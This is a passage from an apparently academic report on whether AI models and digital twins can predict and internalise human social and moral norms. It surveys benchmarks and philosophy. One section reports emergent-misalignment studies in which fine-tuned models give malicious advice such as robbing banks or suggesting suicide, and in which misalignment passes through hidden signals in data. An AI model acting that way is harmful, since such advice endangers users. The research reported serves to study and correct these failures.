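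To apply a norm as Joan does, someone must therefore predict what a group finds appropriate, work out what other people think and expect, and adjust their conduct during an encounter, for instance when the widow starts talking about the death herself. Researchers have mostly tested these abilities separately.

### Predicting what people find appropriate

Language models are very good at predicting what Americans on average find appropriate. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. They used ratings from 555 Americans, who had each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). They asked GPT-4.5 to estimate each scenario's average rating five times, then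 averaged its estimates.

GPT-4.5's estimates explained 89% of the variance in the average human ratings and were off by 0.68 points on average. All 555 participants were further from the averages. Participants could only give whole numbers, which put them at a slight disadvantage, but GPT-4.5 was still closer than 553 of them when the researchers rounded its estimates. Without rounding, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 were each closer than at least 98% of participants.

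The models also made some of the same mistakes. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60, so averaging several models would not remove all of the errors. For example, people rated reading in church 6.43 on average, while GPT-4.5 estimated 2.73, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also rated it too low. Strimling and colleagues suggest that people thought of hymns and scripture, while the models treated reading as a private activity that might disturb the service. All four models also rated mumbling at the cinema too harshly, although it may be the most considerate way to talk there.

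The participants gave their own ratings, while the models had to predict the average. A model that comes closer to the average than every participant therefore cannot be reproducing the ratings of any of them. Suppose five people rate an act 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, and the 8 is Joan's. The average is 5, so a program that answers 5 has no error. Joan's rating is 3 points off, and a perfect simulation of her would be too.

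Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks differed, but they defend the comparison by arguing that a rating of appropriateness is mostly a person's estimate of a shared standard. They also suggest asking people to predict the average, which would make the comparison fairer and help separate personal opinions from normative expectations. The landlords in the 1972 study misjudged one another, so a model could predict their own opinions perfectly and still be wrong about what they expected of other landlords.

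### Ninety societies

Three of the same researchers then tested models across cultures and got much worse results. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) used ratings of 150 scenarios by 25,422 people in 90 societies. The researchers asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average rating of each scenario.

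The models underestimated how much societies differ. For a typical scenario, their estimates varied between societies only 43% to 49% as much as the survey averages did. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter. The correlation across societies between their estimates and the survey averages, calculated for each scenario, averaged between 0.23 and 0.33. The models did better on kissing and flirting than on ordinary behaviour such as talking or reading a newspaper, perhaps because people write more about cultural differences in what counts as vulgar.

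Asking the models in the local language helped a little. But none of the four models, whether prompted in English or Arabic, recovered the measured difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where participants had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. When the prompt named no society, three models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States, and the fourth gave answers second closest to its United States estimates.

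The survey samples were not nationally representative. About 70% of participants in a typical society were students, which might explain some of the mismatch. But asking GPT-5 specifically about university students raised its average correlation with students' ratings only from 0.28 to 0.30.

These results matter for a simulated person because a model may fill gaps in an interview with what is typical. If Joan had lived in Algiers and hadn't mentioned funerals, her twin's answers about what her neighbours expect at one could be based on a version of Algerian norms that is too similar to those of other countries.

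### Working out what someone believes

Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs, wishes and intentions to others *theory of mind*, and often test it with a false-belief task. In a well-known version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves it to a box. To pass, a child must say that Sally will look in the basket, where she believes the marble is, even though the child knows it is in the box.

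Language models can do very well on tests of social understanding. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which GPT-4 matched people on questions about false beliefs and outperformed them at understanding irony and other non-literal remarks. GPT-5 did even better in an experiment reported in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), assigning a probability of about 100% to the place where a character believed an object was. Its answers showed no "curse of knowledge", the tendency to let what we know affect our judgement of what someone else believes. If Joan is prone to this bias, a faithful simulation of her should sometimes make the same mistake.

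Small changes to a familiar task can still cause errors. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman altered several tasks so that the character no longer had a false belief. In one, he made a mislabelled bag transparent, so its contents were visible. Earlier models often answered as if the character believed the label. According to *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), newer models handle such changes better, especially when they reason before answering, though two of the altered tasks remain difficult. A model might fail them because it doesn't work out that people can see into a transparent bag, which is a gap in its knowledge of physical objects more than in its understanding of what people believe.

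Some evidence on models released in 2026 comes from harder questions about beliefs within beliefs, such as "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" If all four watched someone move the cake and saw one another watching, that one event is enough to answer the question. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that only 3 of the 120 four-layer questions in an earlier test depended on four separate events. The paper introduces 1,000 new questions in which each layer depends on a different event.

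| Model | One person's belief | A belief about a belief | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0% | 62.0% | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5% | 33.0% | 16.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5% | 34.5% | 17.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0% | 49.0% | 14.5% |

The models gave these answers without extended reasoning. When the researchers turned it on and used only the questions based on prose stories, average accuracy with four layers rose from 20.0% (the average of the last column) to 60.5%. In a small pilot, people got only 6.7% of the four-layer questions right, though they couldn't reread the stories. So the models' low scores at this depth don't show that they are worse than people.

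The column for questions about a belief about a belief is the most relevant to social norms. Joan's normative expectation is a belief about what her neighbours believe one ought to do, so a model of her has to track both her belief and theirs. On the prose stories, models asked to reason step by step averaged 62.0% on these questions. However, the questions are about the locations of objects, and tracking who saw a cake move may be harder or easier than estimating what neighbours think about funerals.

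### Using a belief to predict and judge behaviour

A model can identify what someone believes but fail to use that belief when predicting what the person will do. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary takes it to the cashier in a supermarket. The model has to answer whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and, after being told that she paid, whether that was reasonable. Each question has two options, so guessing would score 50%.

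| Model | What she knows | What she will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

Scores far below 50% suggest a systematic mistake. The models often judged Mary as if she had known about the mould, even though they had correctly answered that she didn't. In another story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o, reasoning step by step, concluded that the neighbour would keep a safe distance and call animal control. This mistake looks like the curse of knowledge, which GPT-5 didn't show in its answers about false beliefs.

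The same mistake would be serious in a model of someone's moral judgement, because blame often depends on what a person knew. A simulated Joan might blame a nurse for giving a patient a mislabelled drug, while the real Joan would see that the nurse couldn't have known the label was wrong.

Gu and colleagues found that a reminder can help models much. When the prompt included the first question and the model's own answer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on the questions that followed rose to 96.9% for behaviour and 84.1% for judgement. GPT-4o reached 82.8% for behaviour but only 42.2% for judgement. Claude could evidently use the information but often didn't without the reminder.

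In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) found a similar pattern in small open models. Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.4% on what the characters knew but only 28.9% on what they would do. A reminder raised its score on behaviour to 63.2%. Showing it a solved example instead of a reminder raised that score to 66.0%, but lowered its score on judgement from 26.2% to 14.0%. The figures depend on how researchers run the test, since the same Llama model scored 54.6% on judgement in the study by Gu and colleagues.

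The SimpleToM results may not hold for this year's models, because the newest leading model they include is GPT-5, from August 2025. A related test suggests that newer models can do much better. *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations involving counselling, emotional support or requests for charitable donations. Most of the 14 models tested identified a speaker's beliefs, feelings and intentions at least 80% of the time. In another task, the models were given only a description of these mental states and had to choose between four possible continuations of the conversation. Most scored near or below the 25% expected from guessing, but Gemini 3 Pro scored about 83%.

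The second task is artificial because it withholds the earlier conversation, which someone predicting a reply has usually heard. The models' accuracy rose steadily as the researchers restored the dialogue. A professional counsellor and one of the researchers did the task almost perfectly, but on only 20 questions. The result is evidence that models differ in how well they use mental states, but weaker evidence that most would fail in an ordinary conversation.

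A simulated person should also reason consistently from people's actions to their mental states and back. If the model infers from Joan's silence that she fears seeming rude, it should also predict that she will keep quiet when told that she fears seeming rude. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026) tested this consistency and found that GPT-4o's predictions of people's actions were unrelated to the mental states it inferred from their actions.

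### Acting with others

Taking part in a joint task is harder than answering questions about it. In *EnactToM* (2026), agents have to decide when to communicate, whom to inform and how to work through partners with limited abilities. On the hard tasks, all seven leading models scored 0.0% on a measure that requires repeated success, while averaging 45.0% on questions about beliefs. On a more lenient measure, which averages single attempts, a Gemini Pro model answered 63.3% of the belief questions correctly but completed only 6.7% of the tasks. Some of these failures may come from poor planning more than from poor understanding of the partners.

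The characters in Smallville, the virtual town of *Generative Agents*, sometimes broke simple norms. Some entered shops after closing time. Others walked into an occupied one-person bathroom, apparently assuming that it held several people, as dormitory bathrooms usually do. The characters were also too polite and agreeable. For example, the one who organised the Valentine's party rarely refused others' suggestions for it. Nobody compared the town with a real community.

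Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, studied how a group of models comes to share a convention. They repeatedly paired agents at random and had each choose a name from a list. Agents gained points if they chose the same name as their partner and lost points if they didn't. Each agent could see only its own recent rounds, but the populations still settled on a single name. Some names won more often than others even when individual agents had shown no preference for them. The researchers then added agents that always chose the same alternative name, and once this minority was large enough, the rest of the population switched to that name.

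The design comes from earlier experiments with people. In a 2018 study that Baronchelli also worked on, a committed minority of about 25% could overturn a convention in human groups. The 2025 experiment had no human groups, and the size of the minority needed varied between models, so it doesn't show that populations of models change their conventions as people do.

Even a close match would not show that the agents had a social norm in Bicchieri's sense. To match its partner, an agent only needs to predict which name the partner will choose (an empirical expectation), without believing that others *ought* to use that name (a normative expectation). Researchers could test for normative expectations by giving some agents a reason to choose another name and seeing whether others criticise or punish them for it.

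*An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives moral dispositions a larger role. It simulates a prehistoric band of hunter-gatherers, using a prompt to assign each agent one of four dispositions. Universal agents help everyone, reciprocal agents help those who help in return, kin-focused agents help only relatives, and selfish agents help nobody, not even their own children. The agents collect plants, hunt, share food, talk, rob, fight and reproduce. They lose health over time and die when it reaches zero. Children inherit their parents' disposition.

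Across 20 runs in four settings, universal and reciprocal agents survived most reliably, and selfish agents did badly. The prompts determined how individual agents behaved, but not which type would survive. Before acting, each agent checked whether its plan was faithful to its assigned type. The researchers also chose the rewards. For example, hunting together is safer and more likely to succeed, which favours agents that cooperate.

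Zhou and colleagues report that their findings held up when they changed the language model, parts of the agents' design and the wording of the prompts. These checks make it less likely that the findings depend on one model or prompt, but the findings could still depend on assumptions about cooperation that all the models learned from similar texts. None of the checks compares the simulation with human groups. The simulation can suggest how morality might have evolved, but it is weak evidence of how it did. It also doesn't settle whether agents that follow their assigned morality this faithfully actually hold it.

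### Norms written as rules

Before language models, researchers who wanted simulated agents to follow a norm usually had to write it into the program. In the simplest models, based on game theory, an agent's morality amounts to a strategy for when to cooperate and when to cheat. More complex agents can have memories, social networks and rules for when to comply, such as the two-threshold rule for Joan's silence. The modeller has to think of every condition in advance, but anyone can read the rule and change a threshold to see what happens.

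In *Minding morality*, Diallo, Shults and Wildman (2020) argue that simulations used to evaluate policies fail if they leave out a society's moral culture. One of their examples is the Covid-19 pandemic, when models predicted how much restrictions on contact would reduce infections. The effect depended heavily on whether people complied, which depended on their values and norms.

They tested the argument on a simulated Western city with a majority and a minority group, whose members form attitudes toward each other through personal contact. In one version, anyone could interact with anyone. The other two added norms about contact between adults and children and between men and women of the two groups, with one version modelled on an open Western society and the other on a more conservative one. The three versions differed only in the probability that two agents would interact when they met.

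A hypothetical example shows how such a norm could change a policy's apparent effect. Suppose a new community centre brings a majority woman and a minority man together 50 times a year, and their attitudes soften after 20 conversations. If they talk at 80% of their meetings, they have 40 conversations and the centre succeeds. If a norm against such contact lowers that share to 10%, the centre fails because they have only 5 conversations.

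Diallo and colleagues report statistically significant differences between the versions with and without norms. Some difference was expected, because the norms act directly on the contacts that shape attitudes in the model. The experiment shows that leaving norms out can change a simulation's results, but only data from a real city could show that including them makes its predictions more accurate. Diallo and colleagues accept this and propose checking a simulation against a real society before and after a policy takes effect.

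Language models give simulated people a good deal of knowledge about norms without anyone having to write it down. But the survey of 90 societies suggests that this knowledge is least reliable in distinguishing one society's norms from another's, which is where policy simulations need it most. A simulated Algiers could have plausible norms that are mostly those of other places. Modellers could instead put surveyed local norms into the agents' prompts, then check whether the agents' behaviour varies between societies as much as real people's does.

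## Can a learned system internalise a norm, or only reproduce it?

Someone who watches a road junction for a week will learn to see a red light as a sign that the next car will probably stop. A driver who accepts the rules of the road sees it as a reason to stop and to criticise anyone who doesn't. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew this contrast in *The Concept of Law* (1961) and called the driver's attitude the internal point of view. Language models start out rather like the observer, because most of their training consists of predicting what people have written. Philosophers disagree about whether such a system could also acquire the driver's attitude.

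Shapiro's *What Is the Internal Point of View?* also discusses the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man", who, like the observer, lacks the internal point of view. He obeys the law only to avoid punishment. Unlike the observer, he has to decide whether to stop, but he stops only because of the fine. To anyone watching from the pavement, he looks just like a driver who accepts the rule, so perfect obedience doesn't show that someone has internalised a norm.

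### Guiding conduct

Hart thought that acceptance shows in what people do. As Shapiro reads him, a person accepts a rule if she intends to follow it, criticises others who break it using words such as "ought" and "wrong", and doesn't object when other people make such criticisms. She doesn't need any particular feeling, and she can have almost any motive. Hart mentions long-term self-interest and the mere wish to do as others do, and Shapiro adds that judges might apply the law simply to collect their pay.

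Hart was writing about people, but functionalists, who define mental states by what they do, can extend his account to machines. On a functional view, a system has internalised a norm if it consistently uses the norm to guide its conduct, applies it to new cases, and criticises breaches, including its own. The main argument for this view is that we have no other evidence that other people have internalised a norm. Joan's friends think she has internalised honesty because she quit a job over false delivery notes and would probably do it again. If a machine passed every test they could apply to Joan, they would need a reason to treat it differently.

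Stenseke compares a machine that behaves as if it had a mind to a stage magician, whose trick isn't real magic even if it fools the whole audience. Hart's distinction between internal and external statements makes this worry about imitation more specific. An internal statement, such as "It was wrong of me to keep my hat on in church", normally expresses acceptance of a rule. "Episcopalians think men should take off their hats in church" is an external statement, which an atheist could make. When a twin produces the sentence "The doctor did right", it has the form of an internal statement, but it could be short for an external one, "Joan would say that the doctor did right". A functionalist would reply that one sentence couldn't settle the matter for a person either, but that conduct across many situations could.

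### Correction by others

Even conduct across many situations does not show which rule someone is following, because any finite stretch of behaviour fits many different rules. Ludwig Wittgenstein raised this problem, and Saul Kripke gave a well-known example in 1982 of a person who has only ever added numbers below 57. Her answers fit addition, but they also fit "quaddition", which matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Nothing in her past answers shows whether her rule requires 125 or 5 for 68 + 57.

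Tests of moral models leave the same gap. Suppose there are only ten possible cases of lying, each either right or wrong, and a twin has matched Joan's verdict in six. The twin's verdicts on the other four could go 2⁴ = 16 ways, so 16 rules fit the evidence. One might permit lies to the dying, while another permits any lie told by a doctor. In general, testing n cases out of N leaves 2^(N − n) rules, so testing 100 cases out of 1,000 leaves 2⁹⁰⁰. Most of these rules are absurd, and a model trained on human text probably wouldn't follow them, but its past verdicts don't rule them out.

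Kripke argued that how a person is disposed to answer can't establish which rule she is following. Her dispositions include tendencies to make mistakes, so they can't show which answers are mistaken. His solution was that other people supply the standard by checking her sums and correcting her. On this view, only a participant whom others can hold to account follows a rule. Hart distinguished rules from habits in a similar way. Most people in Joan's town might have tea at four out of habit, and not mind if she has hers at five. Having tea at four is a rule only if they criticise people for departing from it and regard that criticism as legitimate.

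Machines do badly by this standard. Stenseke imagines a driverless car, programmed to hit as few people as possible, that swerves away from two pedestrians and hits one. People might blame the programmer or perhaps the passenger, but blaming the car seems misguided. A chatbot is a harder case because it can apologise and correct itself. A researcher could test it by criticising its conduct and checking whether it behaves differently a month later. Unless the system keeps a record of the criticism, it won't carry over to the next conversation. Delphi+ improved only because its designers retrained it on people's corrections.

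The rule-following problem applies to people as much as to machines, though, so it can't by itself show that machines follow no rules. The social view also makes internalisation depend on how others treat someone, but a woman wouldn't lose her principles if her neighbours refused to treat her as responsible for anything. Stenseke finds a similar tension in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, where other characters' views of an artificial companion determine her moral standing, whatever her inner life is like.

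### Caring about right and wrong

Some philosophers think that internalising a moral norm also requires feeling. The usual example is the psychopath, who may know which acts people call wrong but feels no guilt about doing them. On this view, he knows the norm in roughly the way Hart's observer does. The philosopher Kenneth Himma goes further and argues that agency requires consciousness. As Stenseke summarises his case, actions come from mental states, a being without a conscious perspective has no point of view to act from, and it would be odd to praise or blame something that experiences nothing.

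The opposing tradition, which goes back to Immanuel Kant, bases morality on reason. Emotions can push people into acts they wouldn't choose, and animals have emotions but we don't hold them morally responsible. The philosopher Shelly Kagan imagines a planet of advanced robots that have communities, culture and long-term plans but no sentience. They could still act on agreed principles, such as a ban on killing robots. Kagan argues that such robots would deserve moral consideration, but his example also makes it easier to imagine following norms without feeling anything.

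The robots' norms might still differ greatly from ours. Beings that feel no pain and can restore one another from backups might regard destroying a body as a minor offence and deleting a backup as murder. So even a machine that was a full ethical agent in James Moor's sense wouldn't necessarily have human morality, and it could be a poor model of Joan even if it held its own norms sincerely.

The affective view is hard to turn into a test. A researcher could look for signs of guilt after a model breaks a rule, but a model trained on human writing can produce convincing expressions of guilt whether or not it feels any. A survey by cognitive scientists and philosophers, which Stenseke cites, instead looked for features that leading theories associate with consciousness. It found no obvious technical barrier to building systems with those features, provided that consciousness consists in performing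 the right computations, an assumption some people reject.

### Playing a part

The role-play view concerns who holds the norms a model expresses. Murray Shanahan and two colleagues argued in 2023 that a chatbot is best understood as playing a character. They described a guessing game in which the model is supposed to think of an object and answer yes-or-no questions about it. If the player gives up, the model names an object that fits all its answers. But if the player reruns that last step, the model may name a different object that fits equally well, which suggests it had not chosen one beforehand.

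A twin's reasons might work in the same way. Suppose Joan's twin approves of the doctor's lie and gives her father's peaceful death as the reason. A researcher could keep the verdict fixed and regenerate the explanation 50 times. If the twin sometimes cited the doctor's experience or the patient's age instead, its verdict may not have rested on any single reason. Stable reasons would be better evidence that the twin had internalised a norm, though it could also give them if it were only playing a consistent role.

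The transcript swap described at the start of the report supports the role-play view, because the same weights can express either Joan's norms or her brother's. But something has to stay the same while the roles change, and developers train models to be honest and avoid harm. The model is more likely to have internalised these norms than a twin's, and most of the relevant experiments test them instead.

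### When stated values and choices differ

The functional view requires norms to guide conduct, so a model that endorses a value should usually choose acts that express it. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, tested seven models on 56 values from Schwartz's theory. They combined 12 countries with 11 topics to make 132 settings, such as health in Nigeria, and paired each setting with every value, for 7,392 cases. In each case, a model stated whether it agreed with the value and, in a separate task, chose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it. They worded each task in eight ways and averaged the answers.

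| Model | Endorsed the value, chose against it | Rejected the value, chose in line with it | Cases with a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 626 | 427 | 14.25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 903 | 203 | 14.96% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 415 | 729 | 15.48% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 36 | 1,385 | 19.22% |

The models' choices therefore matched their stated values in more than 80% of cases. Some of these matches would occur by chance, because 70% to 80% of the answers were "agree". Two unrelated sets of answers would match 58% of the time if each contained 70% "agree" (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), and 68% of the time if each contained 80%. Shen and colleagues emphasise a stricter score that focuses on rejected values. Random answers would score about 0.3 on this measure, while GPT-4o-mini scored 0.56 and GPT-3.5-turbo scored 0.18.

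Some of the mismatches may not be failures to act on a value. One model, for example, endorsed loyalty but chose to openly criticise members of its religious group when it disagreed with them, as plenty of loyal people would. A language model wrote the descriptions of the actions, and human annotators rated only 88% of a sample as correct, so some mismatches probably come from poor descriptions. People have value-action gaps too, but the researchers didn't give them the same tasks for comparison. The models only selected sentences describing actions, and the newest model tested dates from 2025. The study does show that a questionnaire about a model's values is an unreliable guide to its choices.

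A gap can also appear because a model follows a different norm from the one researchers expect. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, asked 12 models about two patients who need the same kidney, one of whom has harmed his health, for instance by heavy drinking. They ran seven of the models both with and without extended reasoning, which gave 19 versions, and compared the answers with those of people in an earlier study.

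Models and people rated patient B almost equally responsible for his behaviour, averaging 4.43 and 4.42 out of 5. But 67.6% of people gave the kidney to patient A, compared with 24.7% of answers from models without extended reasoning and 9.4% from models with it. Most models nearly always chose to allocate the kidney at random, whereas models in the earlier kidney study by Dickerson and colleagues rarely flipped a coin. Hosseini and colleagues attribute this difference to their scenario, in which the patients were alike except for the harmful behaviour.

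The models also rated deciding on the basis of patient B's behaviour as more unfair than people did, at 5.6 against 3.9 on a seven-point scale. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that the models are consistent but follow a norm of equal treatment that most human participants didn't apply. The choices were similar when the scarce treatment was for lung cancer or a worn hip. There were exceptions, such as Llama-4-Scout, which gave the kidney to patient A almost every time.

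The models' preference for random allocation meets much of the functional standard. It guides choices, extends to other treatments and comes with criticism of the alternative. It also illustrates the earlier point that a machine's norms needn't be human ones, although equal treatment is a familiar human idea and many people in the study also chose at random.

### Do the reasons make a difference?

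People usually expect someone who has internalised a norm to act *because of* it. Models with extended reasoning write out intermediate steps before answering. Hosseini and colleagues examined these steps in cases where a model held patient B highly responsible but still chose at random. Most of the texts described him as responsible, then gave fairness as the reason for setting that aside. This is consistent with a fairness norm determining the choice, but the written steps may not reflect everything that produced the answer.

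A better test is to change the reason and see whether the verdict changes. If a model cites reason R for a verdict, its influence is roughly

influence of R = p(verdict | case with R) − p(verdict | case without R)

The kidney study included a test like this. In one version, patient B knew that his behaviour could damage his kidneys, and in another he had no easy way of finding out. Models without extended reasoning gave the kidney to patient A in 37.4% of answers in the first version and 12.6% in the second. Patient B's knowledge therefore influenced the models' choices, whereas people's judgements barely changed between the two versions.

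Details with no moral relevance sometimes influence models' moral judgements, though they shouldn't. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* describes tests based on the Moral Machine's driverless-car dilemmas, in which very small changes to the options' labels were enough to change conclusions about what a model preferred. Those tests included Llama 2, from 2023, so newer models may be steadier. In the rewording test described earlier, models had the opposite fault. Their ratings changed too little when the meaning of a scenario changed.

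People don't fully pass this kind of test either. Stenseke cites the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who argues that moral judgements mostly start as gut reactions and that people find reasons for them afterwards. In experiments on "choice blindness", people chose one of two photographs, and the experimenter secretly handed them the other. Many then explained why they had preferred the one in their hand. If internalising a norm required every stated reason to be the real one, few people would qualify. A fairer standard would require relevant reasons to influence a verdict more than irrelevant details do.

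### When narrow training changes conduct broadly

Another way to test how firmly a model holds a norm is to train it on something that seems unrelated. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

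Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and extended it to bad advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. They asked each fine-tuned model 44 questions and counted answers that showed an intention to harm or control people or that promoted illegal or unethical acts. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct advice had no such effect. Training on subtly wrong advice led to slightly more harmful answers than training on obviously wrong advice.

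To find out why, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a model's internal activity into separate features, each with its own direction. They looked for features that became more active after the bad training, then tested their effects by steering:

new activity = old activity + (strength × direction of the feature)

The researchers named one feature that stood out the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, while subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed them. When the researchers rewarded a reasoning model for bad answers, references to a "bad boy" persona sometimes appeared in its written reasoning. Fine-tuning on about 200 harmless examples was enough to undo the damage from the insecure code.

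These results give some support to the role-play view. A character who gives people dangerous advice about their brakes might well recommend robbing banks too, whereas a model that had only learned to give bad car advice would have no reason to. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models and traced them to texts about villains, domination and harmful agency in a collection of a million web documents of the sort used for training. The fine-tuning also weakened features connected with the model's identity as an assistant.

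"Persona" is the researchers' interpretation of these features, though. Unlike a persona prompt, fine-tuning can make a model behave badly in conversations that never mention a character. If a model plays a part in nearly every situation, that part starts to meet the functional standard for the model's own character. However, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the change in behaviour varies between questions and that the original model's internal activity partly predicts where it will appear.

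A model can also follow one norm while violating others. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7% and lowered its score on a separate honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. One method of steering the model towards honesty raised its honesty score to 79.4%, above the original level, but its rate of misaligned answers on the other questions was still 24.2%.

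A few thousand examples can overturn these models' norms, but a functionalist who concluded from this that the models hold them weakly might be too hasty. Fine-tuning is more like altering someone's brain than tempting them with money, and people's values can change after brain damage too. The speed of the reversal also suggests that the training left the original dispositions largely in place.

Fine-tuning a twin on one person's records might change more than researchers intend. If the person gave bad advice about cars out of ignorance, training on it could make the model generally malicious. Wang and colleagues offer some reassurance. They found that training on text written by people caused broad misalignment only when the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Training on another model's output may carry a less visible risk. *Language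 models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* shows that number sequences from a misaligned model can pass on its misalignment, even after researchers remove numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

### Competence and performance

A model can give good moral answers without basing them on good reasons. The philosopher Joshua May calls the ability to give good answers *moral performance*, and the ability to base them on morally relevant considerations *moral competence*. In 2026, he and researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities published a roadmap in *Nature* for testing moral competence. The roadmap identifies several problems with existing tests, according to his university's news service (UAB Reporter, 2026).

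Models have probably seen the standard dilemmas, along with people's comments on them, during training. The researchers therefore want unfamiliar cases, such as one involving artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. Models also sometimes give opposite answers to the same question when it appears as multiple choice and when it asks for a short written reply, so the roadmap recommends asking each question in several formats.

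It also recommends varying morally relevant and irrelevant details separately. For example, deceiving a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when the aim is to plan a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. A competent model's judgement should change when the party is mentioned but not when the weekday changes. The roadmap doesn't offer a technical solution to moral disagreement between cultures, but it suggests that an international effort may be needed to develop tests for different cultures. May doesn't think current systems are morally competent, but he thinks future ones might be.

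Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, also argue that existing tests may not adequately assess moral reasoning. But researchers haven't agreed on what moral competence is. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, define it as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles, which, read literally, doesn't require acting for the right reasons. *Limitations of Computational Morality* argues that we can't decide whether AI could improve people morally until we know what moral competence involves.

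The roadmap's method would suit digital twins with one change. Experts can list the relevant and irrelevant details for a general moral adviser, but a twin's list has to come from the person it simulates. The day of the week may not affect how most people judge a neighbour for mowing his lawn, but a strict Christian might object only if he does it on a Sunday. Her twin should do the same, even if this would count as a mistake on a general test of moral competence.

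### A twin's two sets of norms

A digital twin runs on a model that already has trained-in norms, which may conflict with those of the person it portrays. In the kidney study, Hosseini and colleagues prompted the models as if they were study participants, yet most of the answers followed the models' usual preference for equal treatment. The simulated participants had no personal history, so the study doesn't show how the models would have answered with a detailed transcript. If Joan thinks a heavy drinker should wait, her twin's answer may depend on how strongly her transcript counteracts the model's preference for equal treatment.

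Suppose, as a simplification, that a twin's rating is a weighted average of Joan's view and the model's default:

twin's rating = (w × Joan's rating) + ((1 − w) × default rating)

Joan rates the doctor's lie 7 out of 7, and the model's default is 2. If w is 0.6, the twin gives 5. For an act where both ratings are 2, the twin gives 2 whatever w is, and looks perfectly faithful. Researchers should therefore ask the model for its answers without any personal information, find the questions where these differ from the person's own answers, and report the twin's accuracy on those questions separately. The comparisons by Park and colleagues suggest that rich material can shift a twin some way from its default towards the person, but moral questions where the two differ need to be tested separately.

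Developers sometimes build "helpful-only" models without safety training. Without those trained-in norms, a model might portray a cruel or prejudiced person more accurately, but a twin built on it could also express cruelty that came from the model and not from the person. The helpful-only model that Wang and colleagues tested gave harmful answers to 7% of their questions before any bad fine-tuning, including suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user.

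A twin doesn't need to internalise Joan's norms to predict her answers. Shapiro distinguishes an observer who only records behaviour from one who also tries to understand what the rules mean to the people who follow them. Hart took the second approach when he described the law, without having to accept every rule he described. A good twin could likewise predict Joan's guilt without feeling guilty, and represent her reasons without treating them as reasons for its own conduct.

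However, the twin would have to represent whether Joan accepts a norm or merely goes along with it. Joan keeps quiet about the death at funerals only because her neighbours expect her to, while one of them does so because he thinks asking about it is wrong. If a newcomer asked the widow what had happened, the neighbour would probably object and Joan might be relieved. A twin that had learned only that both of them keep quiet would miss this difference.

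A twin that acts for Joan over several weeks needs something closer to functional internalisation, because her norms must keep guiding what it does when other people argue with it or offer it an easier option. It should refuse to approve a false delivery note on the twentieth request as well as on the first. This steadiness would matter even if the twin were only playing a part. But if it approved one in her name, Joan, not the twin, would feel guilty and have to answer for it.

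## When, if ever, should a simulation decide for the person it models?

Suppose Joan has a severe stroke that leaves her unable to speak or understand questions, and she left no instructions. Her doctors can keep her alive with a feeding tube or let her die, and they turn to her brother. In most American states, he would be expected to choose what Joan would have chosen, even if he would choose differently for himself. This is the substituted judgement standard, and a person who decides for a patient in this way is a surrogate. The usual justification is respect for the patient's autonomy, including the values she held while she could still decide.

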